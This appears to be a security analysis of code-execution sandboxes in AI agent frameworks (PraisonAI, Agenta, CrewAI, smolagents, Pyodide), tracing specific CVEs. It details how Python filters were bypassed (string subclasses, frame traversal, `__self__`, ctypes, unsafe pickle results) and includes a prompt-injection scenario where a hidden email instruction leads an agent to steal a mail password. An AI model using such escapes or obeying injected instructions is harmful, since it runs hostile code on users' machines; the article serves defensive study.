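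PraisonAI rates the tool's risk as critical and asks a person to approve its use. An environment variable turns off the approval prompt, and according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-484* (2026), PraisonAI's scripts for chatbots and autonomous agents set it by default. In those deployments, the filter is the only safeguard against a prompt injection running harmful code on the user's machine.

### A subprocess with the user's own rights

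The subprocess is still somewhat useful because it has its own memory, so generated code can't alter the host application's variables the way Eric-z's attacks altered the allowlist in smolagents. If a program hangs, the tool can also kill the subprocess without stopping the application.

The subprocess runs as the same user as the application, so it can read that user's source code, SSH keys and password files, and connect to any address the host can reach. PraisonAI appears to start it without the application's environment variables, where developers often keep API keys. This gives only limited protection, because many developers keep the same keys in a file that the subprocess can read, and on Linux a process can normally read the environment of another process with the same owner.

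Kai Aizen, who reported the last of the five bypasses, notes in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3533* (2026) that nothing filters the subprocess's requests to the operating system. Code that gets past the Python filter therefore meets no second barrier. The same problem arises in mistralrs, a program for running language models. Its subprocess also runs as the same user, according to mistralrs' *Code execution design*, so its server adds an operating-system sandbox by default on Linux and macOS.

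### Five bypasses in eleven weeks

The dates below come from advisory databases, including GitLab's *CVE-2026-34938* (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-40158* (2026). PraisonAI publishes two packages, praisonai and praisonaiagents, with separate version numbers. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47392* matches praisonai 4.6.40 with praisonaiagents 1.6.40. The last entry is listed under a GitHub advisory number, but PT Security's *PT-2026-61774* (2026) shows that it was later assigned CVE-2026-57120.

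| Disclosed in 2026 | Identifier | Severity | Route past the filter | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | CVE-2026-34938 | 10.0 | A custom kind of string that defeats the test for a leading underscore | praisonaiagents 1.5.90 |
| 8 April | CVE-2026-39888 | 9.9 | A deliberate error, which leads to the launcher's full set of built-in functions | praisonaiagents 1.5.115 |
| 10 April | CVE-2026-40158 | 8.6 | A lookup method on `type` that takes the forbidden name as text | praisonai 4.5.128 |
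| 29 May | CVE-2026-47392 | 9.9 | A link from `print` to the module it belongs to | praisonaiagents 1.6.40 |
| 18 June | GHSA-pv2j-rghr-v5r9 | 6.5 | A text template that reads attributes as Python fills it in | praisonaiagents 1.6.59 |

The first attack defeated the guarded `getattr`. The guard decided whether to refuse a name by calling the name's own `startswith` method, which checks how a Python string begins. The permitted built-ins included `type`, which can create a class without a class definition. The attacker's program used `type` to create a string subclass whose `startswith` always returned False, so the guard let every name through. The program then went through the classes in memory to reach `Popen`, as in the smolagents escapes.

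Version 1.5.90 fixed that flaw, but the guard only applies when a program calls `getattr`. When a program uses the usual dotted form, Python's compiled code fetches the attribute directly, so only the AST check can block it. A week after that release, the advisory for CVE-2026-39888 showed that this check was weaker in subprocess mode, which PraisonAI calls "sandbox" and uses by default. That mode had its own list of only 11 blocked attribute names, while direct mode blocked more than 30. Direct mode was also the only one that searched the program's text for dangerous patterns.

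The shorter list lacked the attributes that lead from an error to a frame, Python's record of a running function. The attacking program divides by zero, catches the error and follows it back to the launcher's frame. The launcher has the full set of built-in functions, so the program takes `exec` from there and stores it under another name, because the check rejected only calls that used the name `exec`.

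OSV lists several suggested repairs, including giving both modes the same list and rejecting every attribute that begins with an underscore, much as smolagents had refused all dunder attributes since March 2025. PraisonAI evidently adopted the first suggestion but not the second, because by late May the subprocess used the longer list but still allowed underscore names that weren't on it. It's easy to lose track of what such a list contains. The advisory describes `f_back`, one of the attributes used in the attack, as blocked in direct mode, but the list it reproduces doesn't include that name.

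A bypass of direct mode, where the longer list already applied, followed two days later. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2898* (2026) explains that the check compared only names that followed a dot. A lookup method on `type` accepts the name as quoted text, which the check ignored. JFrog had published much the same trick against smolagents seven months earlier. By May, PraisonAI's check also searched quoted text for forbidden names.

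The May bypass avoided all three repairs, because it used no call to `getattr`, no error and no forbidden name in quotes. In standard Python, `print` and other built-in functions carry an attribute called `__self__`, which leads to the module they belong to. That module contains every built-in function, including those that PraisonAI had withheld. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-463* (2026) goes through the gaps one by one:

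- `__self__` was not on the list of forbidden attributes.
- `vars`, which returns a module's contents as a dictionary, was not on the list of forbidden functions.
- The check for forbidden calls covered functions called by their plain names, but not functions fetched from a module or a dictionary.
- The search of quoted text ran before the program did. The attacker's program joined the name `__import__` from fragments while it was running, so the search found only the fragments.

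The underscore rule suggested in April would have stopped both this attack and the lookup through `type`, as they were written, because each uses a dotted name that begins with an underscore. PraisonAI instead added `__self__` to its list, and programs could still assemble forbidden names at run time.

Aizen's attack in June used that. Python's `format` method fills the gaps in a text template, and a gap can name an attribute of a value, such as the city in a customer's record. Python's compiled code looks up the attribute, so the guarded `getattr` is never called. The AST check also misses the attribute's name if the program assembles it while running. The attack can therefore reach every attribute on the blocklist, including the newly added `__self__`, and the underscore rule would not have stopped it.

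This attack is weaker than the others, however, because the template produces a printed description of the attribute, which the program can read but can't call as it could the object itself. Aizen did not claim a full escape, and estimated that the severity would rise to about 8.8 if someone found a way to execute code with it. As with smolagents, the demonstrations pass hostile code straight to the tool, without a model.

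### What PraisonAI changed afterwards

PraisonAI fixed all five flaws, while Hugging Face appears to have done less in response to its 2026 reports. Aizen had also proposed dropping the claim that the sandbox mode was secure. PraisonAI's documentation for the tool, *Python Tools*, now warns that execute_code "is not a sandbox" and tells developers to isolate the host process themselves before running untrusted code. But just above the warning, the page describes the tool as running code safely in an "isolated execution environment". It also states that the code runs in the host process, although the advisories describe a subprocess as the default.

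In its guide, PraisonAI recommends a Docker container for untrusted code and calls subprocess isolation insufficient for security-critical applications, but its general sandbox settings still default to "subprocess". PraisonAI also advises developers to list blocked paths and imports to protect sensitive resources. According to Snyk's *praisonai@4.2.0*, the subprocess version didn't enforce those lists until praisonai 4.6.81, so developers who used the default got no protection from them before then.

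PraisonAI had also added a stronger option, Sandlock, on 1 April, the day the first bypass became public. It uses Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that restricts which files a process can open. But OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3504* (2026) reports that on a machine without Landlock, PraisonAI logged a warning and ran the code in a plain subprocess. In a test that simulated such a machine, the code read a file outside its permitted folder and made a network connection that the settings forbade. PraisonAI fixed this in version 4.6.61.

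Repairs to execute_code did not protect other parts of PraisonAI that run code. Until version 1.6.78, its separate CodeAgent ran Python written by a model with no AST check, import restrictions or sandbox, according to VulnCheck's *PraisonAI before 1.6.78 Remote Code Execution via CodeAgent* (2026). The check on Python steps in its workflow files was so weak that a plain import of the os module could get past it, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-61438*. The TypeScript edition also had a blocklist, and OSV's *GHSA-p69m-4f92-2v84* (2026) calls the bypass trivial. A developer who upgraded after each of the five advisories could still have been running one of these vulnerable components.

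### Agenta: a proper library with numpy on its allowlist

Agenta lets users write evaluators, which are Python programs that score a model's answers. Users, not models, write this code, but the server still has to run programs its operator can't trust. Agenta confined them with RestrictedPython. This library grew out of Zope, a web server that let users write scripts in the browser.

RestrictedPython rewrites a program before running it. It replaces each attribute read with a call to a guard function supplied by the application, and it blocks names that begin with an underscore. This is more robust than PraisonAI's check because the guard runs during execution, so it checks the complete name even if the program assembled it from fragments. The library's ready-made guard also blocks the string-formatting method that Aizen used against PraisonAI.

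However, these guards cover only the code that RestrictedPython has rewritten. Agenta also let evaluators use numpy, which runs as ordinary Python and compiled code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-6* (2026) describes how an evaluator could reach `os` through numpy. One part of numpy imports `inspect`, a standard module for examining running programs, which gives access to the table of all loaded modules, and so to `os`. None of the names along this route begins with an underscore.

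It is the same kind of leak as the link from `random` to `os` that smolagents blocks. Anyone with an Agenta account could use the leak to run commands on the server. The flaw, CVE-2026-27952, has a severity score of 9.9 and affects self-hosted servers, but not Agenta's Python library used on its own.

Agenta closed the hole in version 0.48.1 by removing numpy from the allowlist, which also took a numerical library away from a feature meant for calculating scores. In version 0.60, Agenta replaced the RestrictedPython sandbox with a different way of running evaluators.

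### Blocklists, allowlists and accidents

PraisonAI's blocklist failed in the same way as PALChain's. OSV's May advisory describes blocklist sandboxes for Python as "fundamentally insecure" and adds that each patch introduces a new opportunity for a bypass. The advisory is right about the insecurity, but its claim about patches is a little unfair to PraisonAI, because these attacks all used holes that were already there, not ones created by earlier repairs. Each repair closed only the hole that someone had just reported.

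An allowlist is a better starting point because anything its author hasn't considered stays blocked. When Agenta's allowlist failed, deleting one entry removed the vulnerability. But each entry also admits everything a program can reach from it, which is hard to judge from the entry itself. PraisonAI's reduced set of built-in functions was itself an allowlist, and three of the five attacks began with `type` or `print`, even though `print` looks harmless. An allowlist is therefore safest when its entries are small and someone has checked what each one gives access to, which is hardly practical for a library as large as numpy.

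Filters on shell commands have similar trouble. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Adversa AI could bypass the command filters of all but one of the agents they tested. The filters compare a command's text with forbidden patterns, but Bash rewrites that text before running it, so a command that looks harmless can become destructive. Other bypasses use everyday utilities such as `find`, which has an option to delete files. The one exception, Continue, blocked every bypass in the survey by evaluating commands in several stages. A careful filter can do much better than a simple one, though passing these tests doesn't prove that it would stop new attacks.

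A filter doesn't have to be complete to help prevent accidents. A model that is trying to help will delete a file with the obvious command, not by following an error back through Python's frames. The filter can block that command and return an error, and the model can then correct its code. PraisonAI's filter blocks `input` and `breakpoint`, which would leave a program waiting for a person who isn't there. A filter can also alert developers to suspicious code. Ordinary programs almost never need a list of the classes in memory, so if a model's code tries to get one, the developer has good reason to stop the agent and check what it has been reading.

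## CrewAI: a Docker sandbox that fell back to a weaker one

CrewAI, another open-source toolkit for teams of agents, began with a sounder design than PraisonAI's. Its Code Interpreter tool ran a model's Python in a Docker container, but when it couldn't reach Docker, it ran the program in the host process, restricted by a Python filter, and the agent continued as usual. Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata found this flaw and three related ones, and CrewAI removed the tool in April 2026.

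### How the Code Interpreter ran a program

Developers had to enable code execution, either by adding CodeInterpreterTool to an agent's list of tools or by setting `allow_code_execution=True` on the agent, which added the tool automatically. Both names make it clear that code will run.

In one example from CrewAI's *Code Interpreter*, the tool's documentation page, a developer asks an agent to generate 100 random points, calculate the correlation between their coordinates and save a scatter plot. The model supplies a program and a list of the libraries it needs. The tool then takes these steps:

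1. It checks whether Docker is available.
2. It looks for the container's image, the template from which Docker creates a container, and builds one if necessary.
3. It creates a container and mounts the application's current working directory in it, which means that the program inside can use the files there.
4. It installs the libraries and runs the program.
5. It returns the program's output to the agent and deletes the container.

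The mounted directory lets the user find the scatter plot afterwards, but it also weakens the container. An application's working directory often holds its source code and a file of API keys. CrewAI warns that generated code could reach sensitive files there, although it says on the same page that the container ensures "safety regardless of its content". Since the program can save a plot in the directory, it can presumably also overwrite the application's source code there. Williams had described this route to the host for smolagents.

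According to CrewAI's page, the tool used SandboxPython instead when Docker was not installed or not accessible "for any reason". SandboxPython ran the program inside the host process, restricted which modules and built-in functions it could use, and didn't install libraries. An unsafe mode, off by default, ran any code directly on the host.

On a laptop without Docker, CrewAI ran every program in SandboxPython, the fallback. The same would be true on many servers, because developers often package the whole application in a container, and a program inside a container normally has no access to Docker. Two developers with identical code and settings could therefore have very different protection.

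### CVE-2026-2275: a module missing from the blocklist

The main account of the flaws is *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read*, which the CERT Coordination Center published on 30 March 2026. The center, at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates the disclosure of software flaws between researchers and vendors.

CVE-2026-2275 concerns SandboxPython's blocklist of modules, which lacked `ctypes`. This standard-library module lets a Python program call functions in compiled C libraries. The operating system's C library has functions for opening files and starting other programs, which Python's `os` module also uses. The filter restricted only Python modules and built-ins, so a program could import `ctypes` and call those C functions directly, even though the filter blocked `os`.

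Like the smolagents interpreter, SandboxPython tried to confine Python from inside the process, but it was much easier to escape. A program only had to import ctypes, a well-known module that smolagents would have blocked because it isn't on the default allowlist.

### CVE-2026-2287: the fallback itself

CVE-2026-2287 covers the earlier step, the switch from Docker to SandboxPython. The CERT Coordination Center says CrewAI doesn't properly check that Docker is still running and falls back to a setting that allows an attacker to run code. CrewAI replied that the tool does check at the start of every execution. The two accounts are compatible because the check worked, but when it found that Docker wasn't running, the tool ran the program in SandboxPython anyway.

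INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2287* (2026) rates the fallback 9.8 out of 10, slightly above the 9.6 that INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2275* (2026) gives the failure to block ctypes. The fallback does seem to be the more serious flaw, because removing it would have made the Python filter unreachable. If CrewAI had only blocked ctypes, the fallback would still have led to the filter, and someone would probably have found another hole in it.

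An attack through these two flaws needed three things:

- The developer had enabled the tool, either directly or through `allow_code_execution`.
- The attacker could influence the agent, either directly or through a prompt injection.
- Docker was out of reach when the program ran.

In unsafe mode, the attacker needed neither flaw. The CERT Coordination Center also says that an attacker can bypass the sandbox even on a host that uses Docker, but doesn't explain how. One way would be through the mounted working directory.

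### Failing open and failing closed

Engineers say that a system "fails open" if it carries on without a safeguard that has stopped working, and that it "fails closed" if it stops. Which is better depends on whether carrying on or stopping would do more harm. In a power cut, the electric lock on an office exit should open so that people can get out, while the lock on a bank vault should stay shut.

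A code tool that fails closed reports an error and delays some work, while one that fails open runs code nobody has read next to the application's credentials. Failing open is clearly worse for any agent that reads text from strangers. For a student whose agent does arithmetic on a laptop, the fallback is convenient and carries little risk, which is presumably why CrewAI built it.

CrewAI defended the fallback in its first statement to the CERT Coordination Center, saying that Docker was the primary environment, that the fallback was documented, and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. The documentation did describe the fallback clearly, but developers can't guarantee that Docker will still be running months after they build an application. Those who needed isolation therefore needed a way to forbid the fallback, and CrewAI was only considering adding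 one.

The application also gave little sign of the change. The tool printed its choice of environment to standard output, where a developer at a terminal might notice it but could easily miss it among the thousands of lines from a busy server. In the source code on CrewAI's documentation page, one method, `run_code_safety`, handles every program outside unsafe mode, so the method name was the same for both levels of protection. CrewAI acknowledged that this "silent fallback" could leave code running with less isolation than users expected.

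An attacker may be able to cause the failure. For example, code in the container could write to the mounted directory until the host's disk was full, which can stop Docker from creating new containers. The next program would then run in SandboxPython. Security engineers call this a downgrade attack, and any system that silently falls back to weaker protection is exposed to it.

PraisonAI made the same mistake with Sandlock, which ran code in a plain subprocess on machines without Landlock. OpenAI's rule for its Agents SDK is that a sandbox client should fail early.

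### A night without Docker

Suppose a retailer uses a CrewAI agent to answer emails from suppliers. Many of the emails contain price lists, and the agent writes short Python programs to check the totals. The developer has installed Docker on the server and confirmed that the programs run in containers.

At 2 a.m. the server installs updates and reboots. The application restarts, but Docker's background service doesn't. An hour later a supplier sends an ordinary price list. Docker is unavailable, so the tool logs a message and runs the program in SandboxPython. The total is correct, and the agent replies to the supplier.

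At 4 a.m. an attacker's email arrives with hidden instructions to run a program that imports ctypes. If the model follows them, the program runs on the server with the application's permissions. It can read the password for the company's mail account and send it to the attacker. The previous evening, the same program would have run in a container, where it could have reached little beyond the working directory. The attacker doesn't need to know that Docker is down, because they can send the same email every night.

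The staff arrive at nine and find every email answered, with little sign that CrewAI fell back to the weaker sandbox. SandboxPython doesn't install libraries, so a few programs may have failed, but a model that receives such an error will often rewrite its program without the library, which hides even that sign of the fallback.

If the tool had failed closed, the first supplier's email would have produced an error at 3 a.m., and so would the attacker's. The staff would have found a queue of unanswered emails, restarted Docker and lost a few hours.

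### CVE-2026-2285 and CVE-2026-2286: tools outside the container

The other two flaws are in tools that fetch data for the agent. CVE-2026-2285 is in CrewAI's JSON loader, which read files without checking the paths it was given. An attacker who could influence the agent could make it load any file the application could read.

CVE-2026-2286 is a flaw in CrewAI's search tools for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant passages in documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The tools accepted any web address, including internal ones, so an attacker could use them for server-side request forgery, the problem Choco094late had raised with smolagents and the `requests` library. The CERT Coordination Center notes that either flaw could let an attacker steal credentials.

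These two flaws probably don't depend on the use of the Code Interpreter, although SecurityWeek's *CrewAI Vulnerabilities Expose Devices to Hacking* reported that all four do. The loader and the search tools have their own code and take their own arguments, so an agent that has them should be vulnerable even if it never runs Python.

The two flaws matter most when Docker is working, because an attacker whose code runs on the host can open files and send requests without them. Code in a container can't reach the host's password files, but the JSON loader runs outside the container, in the application. An attacker can inject an instruction asking the agent to use the loader instead of writing a program. Sandboxing the code tool therefore doesn't protect the host from flaws in the agent's other tools.

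### From a longer blocklist to no tool at all

The CERT Coordination Center notified CrewAI on 5 January 2026. CrewAI's *Changelog* lists a fix for a "code interpreter sandbox escape issue" in a release candidate of 15 March, but gives no details. The fix either concerned a different escape or was incomplete, because two weeks later CrewAI's published plan was still to add ctypes and related modules to the blocklist in a future release.

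The rest of that plan was clearer warnings, better documentation and possibly a setting to make the tool fail closed. The plan would have added a few names to the blocklist, as LangChain had done with PALChain. The setting would have helped only developers who knew about the fallback and turned it off. The CERT Coordination Center advised users to remove or disable the tool where possible, keep untrusted input away from agents and monitor whether Docker was running.

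CrewAI then removed CodeInterpreterTool completely, including the Docker container and SandboxPython, in version 1.14.0, released on 7 April. The release also deprecated `allow_code_execution`, which means the setting still exists but developers should stop using it. The setting no longer adds a built-in tool.

The same release dealt with the other two flaws. In a second statement, dated 20 May, CrewAI told the CERT Coordination Center that shared checks on file paths and web addresses now protect its RAG tool and more than 20 others. The checks block paths that lead outside the permitted folder and addresses on private networks or cloud metadata services. Developers can turn off the path check with an environment variable that has "UNSAFE" in its name.

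CrewAI declared all four issues fixed, but its check on web addresses still had gaps. On 26 June, CrewAI repaired a bypass in its web-scraping code, in which a harmless-looking address passed the check and then redirected the request to another address. On 19 August, it extended the check to every redirect and to the numerical address of the machine that answers. Checking the numerical address matters because an attacker who controls a domain name can point it at an internal machine after the name has passed the check.

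### Which versions are safe

The databases disagree about which versions are vulnerable. INCIBE's entry for the fallback names only CrewAI 1.0.0, although later versions had the same fault. Snyk's *crewai-tools@1.8.0* is more useful because it lists the two Code Interpreter flaws as affecting every version of the tools package before 1.14.0a4, a preview of 1.14.0, and the flaw in the search tools as affecting every version before 1.14.0.

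The first fixed version Snyk lists for the JSON loader, 1.12.0a1 from 25 March, looks too early. CrewAI credits the fix to changes 5310 and 5315 in its repository, which numbers changes in order, and a release on 1 April had only reached 5210. Version 1.14.0 is therefore the sensible minimum for all four.

Version 1.14.0 breaks applications that depend on the Code Interpreter, which gives their developers a reason not to upgrade. If they stay on an older version, they keep the fallback and don't get the checks on files and addresses. CrewAI could have spared them this choice by removing only SandboxPython and keeping the Docker container, but it would then have had to maintain the container and deal with the mounted directory.

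OSV's *CVE-2026-37007* (2026), published on 27 August, describes a related flaw in FileWriterTool, which writes files for an agent. An attacker could run code by supplying a file name that led outside the intended folder. CrewAI had listed a fix for path traversal in that tool on 23 March, five months before the flaw had a public entry.

### The hosted replacements

On 25 April, 18 days after removing the tool, CrewAI released tools for hosted sandboxes from two companies, E2B and Daytona. According to E2B's integration guide, *CrewAI*, the Python tool runs the agent's code in an isolated sandbox instead of on the developer's host. A developer needs an E2B account and key, and the code and its data leave the developer's machine. CrewAI no longer ships a weaker substitute, so the call should fail if the hosted service is down.

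CrewAI's documentation has been slower to change. The Code Interpreter page opens with a warning that CrewAI has removed the tool and now recommends E2B or Modal, another hosted service. Below the warning, the page still recommends the Docker container, describes the fallback and shows how to turn on `allow_code_execution`. CrewAI didn't remove the tool from the examples on an overview page until version 1.15.19, on 4 September. The main text of the CERT Coordination Center's note also still states that no complete patch exists, although CrewAI's announcement of the fixes appears further down.

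## smolagents: remote sandboxes and the data they return

Hugging Face tells anyone who needs real isolation to run generated code away from the host, and smolagents has remote executors for this. One runs the code in a Docker container on the developer's own machine, and the others use the hosted services E2B, Modal and Blaxel. These executors keep the code away from the host's files and credentials, but until May 2026 smolagents read the results in pickle format, which gave hostile code a way to run commands on the host.

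### How a remote executor runs a program

A developer chooses a remote executor with a single setting, such as `executor_type="e2b"`. In an example from Hugging Face's guide, the user then asks for the 100th Fibonacci number, and smolagents takes these steps:

1. It sends the agent's state to the sandbox, including any variables the program will need.
2. It calls the model from the host, using the developer's key, and the model writes a short program.
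3. It sends the program to the sandbox, which runs it.
4. It receives the program's output, and passes it to the model or, if it is the final answer, to the application.

The Docker container runs Jupyter Kernel Gateway, a program that accepts code over a network connection and runs it in ordinary Python, so none of the local interpreter's rules apply. The code and its data stay on the developer's machine, but the container shares the host's kernel. Blaxel uses virtual machines, which are normally slow to start, but according to Hugging Face's reference manual, Blaxel's wake from hibernation in under 25 milliseconds.

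The model's key never leaves the host, because only the host calls the model. If an injected instruction makes the model write a program that searches for keys, the program won't find any in the sandbox. It can still read the variables from the first step, which might include a table of customers, and send them to an attacker if the sandbox has network access. Hugging Face advises developers to switch off any network access the program doesn't need.

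### Agents that call other agents

Keeping the key on the host caused a problem for teams of agents. In smolagents, a manager agent calls another agent as a function in the program its model has written. With a remote executor, that program runs in the sandbox, so the second agent starts there too. It then has to call its own model, but the sandbox has no key. An early edition of Hugging Face's guide described such a call as "a mess", and the guide for version 1.13.0, from April 2025, still listed remote executors as not working with teams of agents.

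The guide's workaround was to run the whole application inside the sandbox. In the E2B version, the developer installs smolagents there, passes in HF_TOKEN (their Hugging Face access token) and sends a program that creates both agents. The Docker version also puts the token in the container, which is limited to 512 megabytes of memory, half a processor and 100 processes, and runs under a user account with almost no rights.

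Those limits protect the host but not the token. The inner agents in both examples use the default executor, LocalPythonExecutor, and only that interpreter keeps their generated code from reading the token. Any of the escapes from it would therefore expose the token. The container also needs a network connection to call the model, and an attacker can use the same connection to send the token out. With the token, the attacker could run models at the developer's expense and, depending on the token's permissions, read or change private files on Hugging Face.

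Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, compared 14 sandboxes for coding agents and pointed out that isolation protects the host from code in the sandbox, but doesn't protect the sandbox's own contents from that code. The software company Red Hat describes a better arrangement, in which the platform adds credentials to requests as they leave the sandbox. Hostile code could still make requests at the developer's expense, but it couldn't steal the credentials.

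One advantage of the workaround, which the guide doesn't mention, is that the host receives the answer as printed text in both examples. The standard remote executors returned Python objects, which turned out to be dangerous.

### Why reading a result could run code

A program's printed output is text, but its final answer can be any Python object, such as an image or an instance of a class the developer wrote. To send an object to another machine, the sender has to convert it to bytes and the receiver has to rebuild it. Python's pickle module is the obvious choice because it is built in and handles nearly every kind of object.

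Loading a pickle can run code because a pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can import and call functions. Python follows them without checking whether the functions have anything to do with the object. *BC-Breaking Change*, an announcement from the machine-learning library PyTorch, calls the format "inherently unsafe" for this reason. The last step of HiddenLayer's attack on LlamaIndex also used a pickle.

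Suppose a smolagents agent summarises web pages, and its developer has followed Hugging Face's advice and set it to run code in an E2B sandbox. An attacker's page contains hidden instructions, and the model follows them and writes a hostile program. The program runs in the sandbox, which holds no files worth stealing, and returns a pickle containing an instruction to start another program. When smolagents unpickles this answer on the host, Python starts the second program there, with access to the application's files and credentials.

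The attacker doesn't need to break out of the sandbox, because the host requests the data and opens it. A virtual machine from Blaxel therefore gave no more protection against this attack than a Docker container. A check inside the sandbox would not have helped either, because hostile code there can alter the code that packs the results.

Attacking the host through a malicious pickle was in one respect easier than escaping the local interpreter. An attacker who faces LocalPythonExecutor has to find a gap in its rules, as superboy-zjc, Nehorai and Eric-z did, whereas the remote sandbox runs ordinary Python, which can produce any pickle. The remote executors were still much safer against a model's mistakes, because a model that deletes the wrong folder deletes it in the sandbox, and it would not write a malicious pickle by accident.

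Hugging Face had promised stronger protection than that. The early guide said E2B made it "impossible for the code to affect your local environment". When Docker support arrived, a post on Hugging Face said developers could deploy agents confidently because the sandbox protected their host machine and infrastructure.

### CVE-2025-14931: out of scope, then a duplicate

Peter Girnus, Demeng Chen and Brandon Niemczyk found the flaw at the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend that reports software flaws to vendors. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) includes a short timeline:

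- On 9 December 2025, the Zero Day Initiative submitted its report to an outside bug-bounty programme.
- On 10 December, the programme rejected the report as out of scope.
- On 11 December, the vendor closed the case as a duplicate of another report. (The advisory gives the year as 2024, evidently a slip.)
- On 12 December, the Zero Day Initiative told the vendor that it would publish the flaw as a "0-day", meaning one without a fix.
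- On 18 December, it published.

The two refusals are hard to reconcile. A programme's scope determines which reports it pays for, and a flaw outside it can still be real. Closing a report as a duplicate implies that someone had already reported the same problem, in which case Hugging Face knew about it and hadn't fixed it. The advisory doesn't identify the earlier report. One candidate on huntr's page for smolagents is "Unsafe Pickle Deserialization in smolagents Leads to RCE" (remote code execution), which a user called jplopezy submitted on 23 July 2025. huntr closed it as informative. If this is the earlier report, the warning had been available for more than four months.

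Nine days is very little time to repair a flaw, and publishing it showed attackers where to look. But the programme and the vendor had both closed the case, so the Zero Day Initiative had no repair to wait for, and developers who relied on the sandboxes had no other way to learn that the protection was incomplete. The advisory's only suggestion was to "restrict interaction with the product". It would have been more practical to run the agent's own process in a second container with no credentials except the model's key, which would have limited what a malicious answer could steal.

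OSV's *PYSEC-2026-543* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 10.0, the maximum. The score is based on the same two assumptions as NVD's 10.0 for CVE-2025-5120: the attack needs no action by a user, and the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

### JSON by default

Hugging Face's fix replaced pickle with JSON as the normal format. JSON can represent text, numbers, lists and named fields but not function calls, so reading it doesn't run code.

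Every remote executor now has an `allow_pickle` setting, which is off by default. With it off, smolagents uses only JSON and raises an error if a program tries to return something that it can't safely convert. With it on, smolagents tries JSON first and falls back to pickle, with a warning, for objects that need it. Each message begins with a label, "safe:" for JSON or "pickle:" for pickle. The security company Aikido (2026) adds in an advisory on the flaw that smolagents now rejects the unlabeled messages that older versions used. Otherwise, an attacker could send a pickle in the old form.

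The host can't trust the label, because hostile code in the sandbox can write any label it likes. The protection comes from the host refusing pickle, whatever the sandbox sends. Once a developer turns on `allow_pickle`, trying JSON first doesn't protect the host, because hostile code can skip JSON and send pickle directly.

Hugging Face's manual for version 1.25.0 says to turn on `allow_pickle` only "if you fully trust the execution environment". A developer could easily take this to mean trusting E2B or Docker, which many developers do. But the environment also contains the model's code, and developers usually use a sandbox because they don't trust that code. Turning on the setting makes sense mainly for someone who wants protection from accidents or needs a larger machine, and whose agent reads nothing written by strangers.

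Under the new default, an agent whose program returns an object of the developer's own class may stop with an error after the upgrade. The developer can usually rewrite the program to return the object's contents as a list or a set of named fields, which takes some work but doesn't reintroduce the vulnerability.

Hugging Face could have kept pickle and restricted it, as PyTorch did for the files in which it stores trained models. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has used a restricted pickle reader by default. The developers had been warning users about the change since version 2.4, and mentioned an intern at ByteDance who had sabotaged the training of models by planting code in such files. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a tool that instead checks a pickle's imports against an allowlist before opening it. The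 company says it will keep extending the list to reduce false alarms, and still advises developers to avoid pickle if they can.

Restricting pickle makes sense when millions of files already use the format. A sandbox returns new data each time, so smolagents had no existing files to support. An allowlist would also have meant working out, again, what each permitted import can reach, which Agenta had already failed to do for numpy.

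### Which release has the repair

Version 1.25.0 fixed the flaw on 14 May 2026, almost five months after the Zero Day Initiative disclosed it. Aikido lists that release as the first fixed version, and its manual shows `allow_pickle` off for every remote executor. Version 1.24.0 came out on 16 January, four weeks after the disclosure, but Aikido lists it as vulnerable. The project's history supports this, because the maintainer Albert Villanova del Moral was still changing the setting's default in smolagents' internal calls in late March.

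A developer who relies on a vulnerability database may get a different answer:

- GitHub's *GHSA-Q9R5-6HRR-9PH7* (2025) lists every version up to 1.23.0 as affected and names no fixed version. GitHub reviewed the entry on 7 May, a week before the repair came out.
- OSV's entry dates from 29 June, six weeks after the repair, but also ends the affected range at 1.23.0.
- Snyk's page for version 1.25.0 lists every version of smolagents as vulnerable, with no fix.
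- Aikido names the right fix but lists only 1.24.0 as affected.

Because of these errors, a scanner that uses GitHub's range will pass version 1.24.0, which still reads pickle, and one that uses Aikido's could pass 1.23.0. A scanner that uses Snyk's will keep flagging applications after their developers have upgraded, so people learn to ignore it. Snyk's entry is partly right, since turning on `allow_pickle` brings the danger back in any version, but it would be more useful if it included this explanation. Developers who use a remote executor should treat 1.25.0 as the minimum version and search their own code for `allow_pickle`.

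### What JSON doesn't make safe

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, argues that developers must treat code written by a model as untrusted. An isolated machine protects the host only if the host also treats everything the code returns as if an attacker had written it, which requires more than a safe data format.

A JSON answer can still contain malicious text. If the application puts that text into a database command or a web page, or uses it as a file name, it should check the text as it would any untrusted user input. In CrewAI's FileWriterTool, an unchecked file name alone was enough to let an attacker run code. The answer can also be very large, so the host should limit how much it reads.

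Printed output is also a risk, because smolagents passes it to the model. If a program in the sandbox downloads a web page and prints it, any instructions on the page reach the model as a prompt injection. The attacker gains little on the host as long as the model can only write more programs for the same sandbox. If the model can also call a tool that runs outside the sandbox, such as CrewAI's JSON loader, the injected instructions can affect the host.

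## Pydantic and WebAssembly: running Python outside the standard interpreter

A remote sandbox needs Docker or an account with a hosted service, and starting one takes time. Some developers avoid this setup and delay by running the model's code on their own machine, in a separate Python interpreter with no direct access to the operating system. smolagents offered this for about a year, using WebAssembly. Pydantic, the company behind a Python data validation library and the toolkit Pydantic AI, built a similar tool, then abandoned it and wrote a new interpreter called Monty.

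### Python compiled to WebAssembly

Pyodide is CPython, the standard Python interpreter, compiled to WebAssembly. The interpreter and all its objects sit in WebAssembly's private block of memory, so a program can't reach the application's objects by following dunder attributes. It may find `Popen`, but it can't start a process because there is no operating system to do so.

Pyodide's main use is in web pages, where Python code needs to read and change the page. It therefore includes a Python module called `js`, which lets a program use JavaScript objects and functions. In a web page, the browser restricts what JavaScript can do. On a developer's machine, Pyodide runs in a JavaScript runtime such as Deno, which blocks access to files, the network and other programs until the developer grants it.

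Code that crosses the bridge into JavaScript has whatever access Deno has. It can also alter other JavaScript in the same runtime, which Deno's permissions don't prevent. The memory boundary is strong, but the harm hostile code can do depends mostly on the bridge and the permissions.

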